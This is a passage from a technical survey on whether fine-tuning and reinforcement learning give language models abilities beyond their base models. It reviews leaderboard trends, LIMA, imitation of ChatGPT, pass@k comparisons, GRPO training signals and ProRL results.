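Zhang and colleagues made roughly this comparison for models that appeared after the leaderboard closed. They split these models into those tuned from families already on the leaderboard and those tuned from new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and compared each group with the MATH Lvl 5 boundary from early 2025. The boundary rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of general improvement among smaller ones. The outliers they single out appear to belong to the new families.

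This suggests that tuning older bases further was not enough to keep mathematics scores rising, which fits the stall claim. But the evidence is fairly thin. In a breakdown of 1,346 of the newly evaluated models, at most 295 had a base from a new family, and a 98th percentile fitted to 295 models depends heavily on the top six or so.

The two groups also differ in who did the tuning. Zhang and colleagues chose popular models from Hugging Face and added recent official releases from companies and institutes, including Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. A large laboratory can spend much more on post-training than a hobbyist who tunes an old Mistral model. If new families did better, the reason may be their bases, the laboratories' own post-training, or both. A fair test would apply the full post-training of a 2025 release to a 2024 base.

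### What pretraining compute leaves out

The compute estimate counts operations but doesn't measure the quality of the training data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that model families differ widely in how much they gain from the same increase in compute. Its measure of general capability, which combines scores on several standard tests, rose by 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. When new families with better data appear on a leaderboard, the boundary can therefore rise at fixed compute even if post-training stays the same.

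The compute estimate also omits distillation. For the Olmo 3 models, which Zhang and colleagues added, it includes Olmo's own pretraining but not the compute that went into the teacher models. If many developers began using stronger teachers at about the same time, the boundary would rise even if their tuning methods stayed the same. The estimate also excludes the compute used to answer questions, which matters most on tests like MATH Lvl 5, where models write out their work.

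Leaked test questions are another possibility. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage on a different mathematics test, the 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring about AIME, but it doesn't rule out leakage on MATH Lvl 5, whose problems had been public since 2021.

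So a flat boundary is easier to interpret than a rising one. A rise in scores at fixed compute could come from better data, teachers or tuning recipes, while unchanged scores mean that all of these together did not raise them.

### Why developers keep tuning older bases

The Korean record might give the impression that developers drop an old base as soon as a better one arrives, since tuned records there followed new bases within about a week. On the English leaderboard, most developers moved much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues list how many models in each period came from each base. Some of the most popular were:

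| Base | Release | Up to June 2024 | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 132 | 63 | 44 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 167 | 113 | 156 | 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | – | 89 | 65 | 50 |
| Qwen2 7B | June 2024 | 23 | 12 | 58 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | – | 14 | 53 | 70 |

In early 2025, developers tuned or otherwise adapted Llama 3 8B into 197 new models, compared with 50 for its successor, which had been available for about six months. The number of new models was rising for Llama 3 8B and falling for its successor. Qwen2 7B was likewise almost twice as popular as Qwen2.5 7B.

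This adoption lag is compatible with the short lag in Korea, because a few quick teams can set records on a new base within days while everyone else stays with the old one for months. The average score of tuned models on a leaderboard therefore understates what the newest bases make possible.

The counts are approximate. Developers often report a model's base themselves, and some derivatives are merges, which combine the weights of several existing models. A merge of old Llama 3 models adds to the Llama 3 count even if nobody has done any new training. Also, not every successor was a large improvement. Llama 3.1 8B is the same size as Llama 3 8B, so a developer whose recipe worked on the older model had limited reason to switch.

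An adoption lag should help test the stall claim, because it shows what happens when people keep working on a base after its replacement has arrived. Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) studied this on the first version of the leaderboard in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* For popular bases from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, they recorded each time a tuned model beat the previous best average score from that base, and how many days after the base's release this happened. They left out merges because it was often unclear which base to credit.

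They concluded that developers exhaust most of the useful approaches in about a month. The best score from Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10 per cent within days of its release. Developers kept improving Mistral 7B and the original Llama beyond the first month, for a total gain of about 15 per cent. Microsoft's Phi models gained very little, perhaps because Microsoft had already optimised them heavily.

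New records become rarer even when there is still room for improvement, so the apparent stall doesn't by itself show that tuning has reached a limit. If 100 tuned models were random draws from the same pool, we would expect about five to set a new record, and half of those records would fall within the first seven models. Vake and colleagues tried to allow for popularity by dividing the gains by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. If that number is each base's final total, the division lowers the whole curve without changing when it flattens. They also judged the one-month figure from the shape of the trend instead of estimating it with a statistical model.

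The finding is also specific to its time. The first version of the leaderboard closed in mid-2024, before RLVR became common among open-model developers, and its tests were already becoming less useful for measuring progress. A month is a reasonable estimate of how long independent developers needed to apply existing methods to a new base, but it is little evidence of what they could do when a new method appeared.

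Even so, Vake and colleagues attribute most of the longer-run improvement to better base models. The model size needed to reach a given score fell steadily during their study, and they think this was largely because well-funded groups released better bases for others to tune. Independent developers made real improvements, but they relied on a small number of companies for their base models.

That reliance has since become more concentrated. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 open models and counted new derivatives on Hugging Face, excluding file-format conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. The share built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent.

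Meta released few models in the last year of that period, so many of the remaining Llama derivatives are probably based on models from 2024. The Qwen figure combines all generations, so it doesn't show how quickly developers move from one Qwen base to the next. It does mean that recent evidence about tuned models comes mostly from Qwen, which matters because Qwen bases respond unusually well to reinforcement learning.

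### How the "pretrained" label became blurred

All these comparisons depend on being able to tell base models from tuned ones. Hugging Face's leaderboard had a separate label for pretrained models, but by late 2023 several developers were putting post-training material into pretraining. The Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 teams included instruction data, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question-answering.

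Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". The model is trained on the kind of task that the test contains, such as choosing between options labelled A to D. This differs from cheating because the model need not see any of the test questions.

They examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all labelled as pretrained and none described by its developer as fine-tuned. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Developers appeared to have become much better at pretraining.

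Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. After this training, the average difference between the two groups was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent advance in pretraining seems to have come from newer models' earlier training on this kind of task.

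Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, only some of the older models received the practice material, and they gained a lead over the rest of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the lead that newer models had. The second changed the format of two other tests. Newer models had no advantage on ARC, a set of school science questions, when models were scored by the probabilities they assigned to full answers, but they led by 12 points when the same questions had lettered options. The same change increased their lead on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 1 point to 11. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but these results don't clearly show that they knew more.

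Whether the ordering claim holds depends on what "better base" means. If it means a higher score on MMLU or GSM8K before fine-tuning, the claim fails here, because bases with very different scores became equally good after the same fine-tuning. The claim is strongly supported if "better" means more pretraining compute, since a simple curve based on compute accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning and 96 per cent in GSM8K scores. This is much stronger evidence than the leaderboard provides, because all the bases went through the same tuning.

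The experiment has limits. It assumes that practice eventually stops helping, so models that had already practised gain no advantage from more. It also covers only two kinds of test in detail, and newer base models may be better in ways that neither measures. Its newest models date from mid-2024, before developers put as much worked reasoning into mid-training as the Olmo 3 team did.

A more recent experiment directly measured the effect of including instruction data in pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. The researchers continued pretraining one partly trained model in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. One run used natural text, including a high proportion of books and academic papers. The other used the same mixture plus 7 per cent instruction data.

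| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The instruction data raised the MMLU score by about 7 points, which happens to match the lead of newer bases in the earlier study. It also more than doubled the GSM8K score but lowered the HellaSwag score. A leaderboard would label both versions as pretrained, so anyone comparing them would conclude that the team that used instruction data was better at pretraining.

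Li and colleagues released full versions of both kinds of model so that others could judge the effect. If Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are right, giving both the same instruction tuning should close most of the gap in their scores, and the higher-scoring base model would be little or no better as a starting point.

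## Instruction tuning with few examples and imitation of stronger models

If a base model that looks weak on a test can catch up after training on a little practice material, fine-tuning may mostly show it what kind of answers the test requires. Two experiments from May 2023 popularized a general version of this view. In both, a modest amount of tuning gave a model the style of a good assistant, and the researchers concluded that its abilities came from the base model.

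### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit fiction forum and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

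Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model that the team had tuned on 52,000 examples.

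Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", which is close to the ceiling claim, and that alignment, their word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, they argue, a small set of examples should be enough.

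LIMA also tested whether more examples would help. Using a smaller base model, LLaMA 7B, it increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, and ChatGPT's grades for the model's helpfulness did not improve. But removing the quality filter on the examples lowered the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA showed that 1,000 good examples can turn a strong base model into a decent chatbot. It is weaker evidence about where abilities come from. The human study did not include a smaller base model tuned on the same examples, so we can't tell how much the 65-billion-parameter base contributed. The raters also chose the response they preferred rather than checking whether it was correct.

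### More imitation data or a bigger base

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined the then-popular shortcut of fine-tuning an open base model on ChatGPT's answers, a form of distillation. They gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which people had already shared online. They then tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of this material, so they could vary the amount of data and the base model independently.

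Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings, but using a bigger base model kept improving them. The contrast was sharper on tests of academic knowledge, factual questions and coding, where extra imitation data left scores flat or lowered them and a bigger base model raised them steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-model developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data, which amounts to the stall claim for this kind of tuning.

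The raters were impressed because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. The researchers measured this by comparing answers to the same prompts:

| | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

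The last column shows how closely ChatGPT matches itself, so it is a rough upper limit. The tone was already right after 20 million tokens. In one example, about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model wrote a tidy overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the errors. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the human study because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the raters never saw one of the tasks on which imitation brought no gain.

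Another experiment complicates the conclusion about base models. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, then tuned LLaMA only on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Base | Before tuning | Broad imitation data | Targeted imitation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
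| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and nearly two thirds for the 13B model. It also raised the 7B model above the untuned 13B model, so on this one narrow task, targeted tuning data helped more than almost doubling the size of the base model.

It's less clear how much of this reflects knowledge. Answers get credit only if they exactly match the reference. The targeted data consisted of answers a few words long, whereas the broad data contained a lot of conversation, so answer length probably explains some of the fall to 10 and the rise to 22. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests.

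### Task scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that chatbot comparisons are too narrow a test. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, following instructions, and "multihop" questions that require two facts in sequence. The full training sets ranged from 2,700 to 15,000 examples.

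Scores on all four tasks kept rising, and the researchers fitted them with a power law:

P = aD^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of tuning examples, and a and b are constants that differ between models and tasks. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the curve gives about 36 per cent with 100 examples, 48 per cent with 1,000 and 62 per cent with the full 7,500. Ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. In coding, b is 23.43 for the same model, so ten times as many examples raise the score by only about a tenth.

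The formula describes the tested range but can't hold far beyond it, because the mathematics curve would pass 100 per cent at around 280,000 examples. Lambert notes in Interconnects that another mathematics dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, brought improvements at up to 14.3 million examples, but he thinks the vast majority of the gains came early.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 per cent of the time. This casts serious doubt on LIMA's original evidence, which came from preference comparisons.

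The types of error help explain the difference. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, and formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. So the superficial alignment hypothesis seems about right for format, but the models kept improving at the task long after they had learned how to present an answer.

The study also supports the ordering claim within each task, where the base that started ahead stayed ahead as the tuning data grew. However, different bases led on different tasks. On the fitted curves, with the full training sets, Mistral 7B scores 49 per cent in mathematics against 22 for Llama 2 7B, but 15 per cent on multihop questions against 19.

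Base size mattered too. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted separate curves to compare Llama 3 models of two sizes, which give these mathematics scores:

| Tuning examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 69% |
| 7,500 | 62% | 86% |

The small model tuned on all 7,500 examples beats the large model tuned on 100, but not the large model tuned on 1,000. Extra tuning data can make up for a weaker base only if the stronger base isn't tuned on it too. The gap between these two models grew from 19 to 24 points as both were tuned on more examples.

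### How little information an ability needs

When a model's score rises over thousands of tuning examples, the model may be learning something new or learning to use an existing ability more reliably. We can test which by limiting how much information the tuning can supply. If a tiny amount is enough to produce the gain, most of the ability must already be in the base model, because it would not fit in the update.

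In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) limited how much fine-tuning could add to a model by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. They then measured how much of the gain from fine-tuning this recovered. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text and far too little to contain a course in mathematics. But they recovered half only in the most favourable cases, and recovering the rest may take far more parameters.

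*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single training example can often bring out a large share of the model's best performance. It also reports that teaching a new ability leaves a measurably different pattern.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into a definition. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a target score δ on a task T, if it can use a model with weights θ:

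C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T using θ

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers tried programs containing prompts, small training sets or small sets of extra weights, and measured the compressed size of each.

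Without such help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised a version of Olmo 3 32B from before mid-training to 72.2 per cent. The best programs at the shortest lengths were mostly prompts with a few worked examples. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. With the same methods, a 7B model that had never been pretrained scored no higher than 1.1 per cent.

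This resolves much of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can reach a good score with very little information and still need much more to gain the last few points, so the hypothesis means little without a target score.

The bit counts somewhat overstate the base model's contribution. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress the examples, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits. The counts also exclude the work of finding a good program, which may involve trying many prompts and training sets.

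Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the ceiling claim. The best program they found for the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, even though it took up about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8 per cent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise that post-training lets a much shorter program achieve a high score, but it also raised the best score by 24 points. Post-training may have added ability, or their methods may only have drawn less ability from the base model than its developer did. The comparison is harder to interpret because the developer's post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems.

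### What tuning changes inside the model

If tuning mainly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, it should make a fairly simple change to the model's internal workings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* with a shift adapter. A language model represents text as lists of numbers at each layer. The adapter adds one fixed list to these at every layer and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The addition is the same for every question, so only the original model can distinguish one question from another.

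The shift adapter raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 18 models. LoRA, a standard method that trains small extra matrices and can treat each question differently, reached 74.5 per cent with roughly a hundred times as many trained parameters.

Of the 18 models, 15 had already been instruction-tuned, so most were not base models in the usual sense. But Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other three, where the constant part of a trained LoRA kept 85 per cent of the gain.

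Learning an ability through a simple change doesn't prove that the base model already had it, either. Gröger and colleagues also trained models on a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of word pairs, which no base model could have known. The shift adapter learned these as well as LoRA did, so even a fixed addition can store new information. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the gain carries over to questions outside the training data.

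### Which abilities need few examples and which need many

A model can learn to hold a conversation from very few examples. LIMA was tuned on 1,000 examples that included no dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. A base model may not need any tuning to produce an assistant's typical answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that base models given examples and hints in the prompt can produce responses as similar to a tuned model's as tuned models' responses are to each other. The hints concern the content of the answer, though, so they account for part of this similarity.

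Vergara-Browne and colleagues also needed only 3,992 bits to raise Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Following exact instructions, such as a word limit, took much larger programs, with the best scores requiring a little over a megabyte. This is odd if post-training mostly teaches format, because obeying a word limit is almost purely a matter of format. The kind of data also matters for this task. On the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted for Llama 3 8B, 5,000 examples with detailed constraints give a score of about 63 per cent, while 15,000 general instructions give about 49 per cent.

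New facts have to come from the tuning data, one by one. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and tuned the model on a simple question about each. They then asked harder questions that combined the event with another fact, such as who the father of a chart-topping singer is. The base model's score rose from 12 to 37 per cent, and the score of a copy first trained on multihop reasoning rose from 27 to 55 per cent. The starting scores suggest that some answers were guessable, but guessing can't explain gains this large. Taken literally, the ceiling claim is therefore false for facts, although supplying them this way is slow and the models still invented details.

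Results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the claim that the base model sets a ceiling on what tuning can achieve. A few worked examples bring out much of what the base model can do, but thousands more keep raising the score. These later gains are compatible with the claim if the base model could already solve the extra problems occasionally, which accuracy on one answer per problem doesn't show. Lambert favours this explanation because reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can outperform millions of supervised examples in mathematics, even though it gives the model no solutions to copy.

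## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

Researchers test whether a base model can occasionally solve a problem by letting it try hundreds or thousands of times. If the ceiling claim is true, the base model will eventually solve every problem its tuned version can.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy result for each problem, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

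pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one answer out of ten is right, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five miss it, so pass@5 is 50 per cent. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated samplings.

A hypothetical test with ten problems shows why the choice of k matters. The base model solves each problem 1 per cent of the time. The tuned model solves each of six problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other four.

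| Attempts per problem (k) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at 92 attempts. Tuning made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it also reduced the number of problems the model can solve at all.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared models that other teams had trained with RLVR with the models those teams had started from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the 2024 AIME competition. They mostly sampled 128 answers per problem, but 1,024 on the two smallest tests.

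The tuned models led when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about 9 points at k = 128. Two tuned models known for strong AIME results initially led their base models by up to nearly 30 points on that test, but the base models still overtook them. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts, although such examples would normally have helped them.

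Tests on coding and visual problems gave similar curves. But the starting models in those tests had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation, so the results don't directly compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model.

Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing averages. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

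Yue and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model's reasoning was unusual for the base. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For an answer of T tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the tuned model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range it gave its own answers, so the tuned model's text looked quite typical of the base model.

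This is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems, because it covers only two problems and an average over a long answer can obscure one decisive step. If a 1,000-token answer contains a step that the base model would take only once in a million attempts, that step raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent, even though the base model would almost never produce the whole solution.

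### Six algorithms and the effect of training for longer

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using six reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). On 821 other Omni-MATH problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2 per cent to between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent. Pass@256 after training was between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the base model.

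The results at 256 attempts are essentially tied. On MATH-500, all six tuned models scored slightly higher than the base model, with 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. These runs support the view that reinforcement learning added little breadth, but they don't show that it must reduce breadth.

A clear reduction appeared only when the researchers kept training with GRPO:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
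|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly fitting the 2,000 problems it was trained on. Most of the drop in pass@256 happened in this later period, so it may be due more to repeating a small training set too many times than to reinforcement learning in general.

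### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

The likeliest reason for the lack of new breadth is the way GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) calculates its updates. It works as in the Olmo example, except that standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are right, but then the model has little left to learn.

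Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a problem gives a useful signal. If the model solves it with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of getting a mixture of right and wrong ones is:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the model samples eight answers to a problem and each has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 7.7 per cent. With a success rate of one in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.08 per cent, so the problem would have to come up in training more than a thousand times, on average, before the model learned anything from it directly.

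The model could still learn to solve a hard problem by practising on easier ones, because it uses the same weights for every problem. If a problem takes three independent steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem 73 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR builds new lines of reasoning out of smaller tasks the model can already do.

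There is some sign in training that reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter base model, with 16 answers per problem. Two variants that put more weight on unlikely tokens reduced the share of problems with all 16 answers wrong much faster than GRPO did, although they were less stable. Problems that had given no training signal evidently began to give one. But a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will still get all 16 answers wrong 85 per cent of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally.

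### Longer training and the problems gained and lost

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues by arguing that most RLVR runs are too short and too narrow to discover anything. They supported this with ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring. One is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which the trainers periodically replace with a newer copy. Liu and colleagues also suggested that the base model catches up mainly in fields such as mathematics, where its pretraining was already strong, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere.

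In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later compared the released ProRL models with their starting model on about 3,400 questions. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

They counted the questions that each model solved at least once:

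| Tuned model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

For every tuned model, the questions that only its base model solved outnumbered the questions that only the tuned model solved. This difference is probably real, because chance should produce roughly equal numbers of each. Some of both would appear by chance, since even two runs of the same model would differ on questions that it solves about once in 8,192 attempts.

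The imbalance looks less severe as a share of the questions each model could have gained or lost, because a starting model that already solves most of a test leaves few questions for reinforcement learning to add. ProRL's starting model had solved about 2,560 questions and failed about 840. Version 2 lost 7 per cent of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 6 per cent of those it had failed. For OLMo 2, both figures are about 12 per cent.

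On one graph-colouring puzzle task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of puzzles at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led at the first attempt, with 28 per cent to the starting model's 4, but trailed at 1,024 attempts, with 30 per cent to 40. On three other puzzle tasks, including a harder kind of graph colouring, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts shown. Those three tasks are the study's best evidence against the view that the base model sets a strict ceiling, and they lie outside mathematics, as Liu's argument implies they would.

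Even thousands of failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a problem k times in a row, and the attempts are independent, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Cai and colleagues calculate that this upper limit is about 1.2 per cent for 256 attempts. For 8,192 attempts, it is about 0.04 per cent. ProRL's lasting gains therefore show that it made some puzzles much easier, but not that the starting model could never have solved them. The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek R1 by training on its solutions, so the comparison doesn't directly measure what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

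*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) takes the problems that a base model failed 256 times and retests them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training went on, so the total number of solvable problems did not rise.

Retesting only the failures exaggerates the gains. A model that solves a problem 0.2 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times, and then a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts, even if it has learned nothing. A second experiment in the same study avoids this bias by comparing total scores. Problems were sorted by how many of eight sampled answers were right, and updates were allowed from only one group at a time. Updates from the group with no successes raised total pass@256 above the base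 model's on both tests, while updates from groups with more successes could lower it. This seems to conflict with the zero-advantage argument, unless the problems were sorted before training and the model later began to solve the hardest ones occasionally.

If so, breadth depends partly on which problems the model is trained on. Training on problems it already solves fairly often may concentrate its answers on familiar methods, whereas rewarding rare successes on hard problems encourages unfamiliar ones. That would also help explain why pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues continued training on the same 2,000 problems.

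Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Tang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, without human-written solutions. They report that an early "discovery" phase widened the range of problems the model could solve, and that a longer "sharpening" phase made it more reliable within that range. This would explain much of the disagreement, since comparing only the start and end of training could miss an early gain. But they describe discovery as unlocking dormant pathways in the base model, which is closer to Lambert's idea of elicitation than to teaching the model something new.

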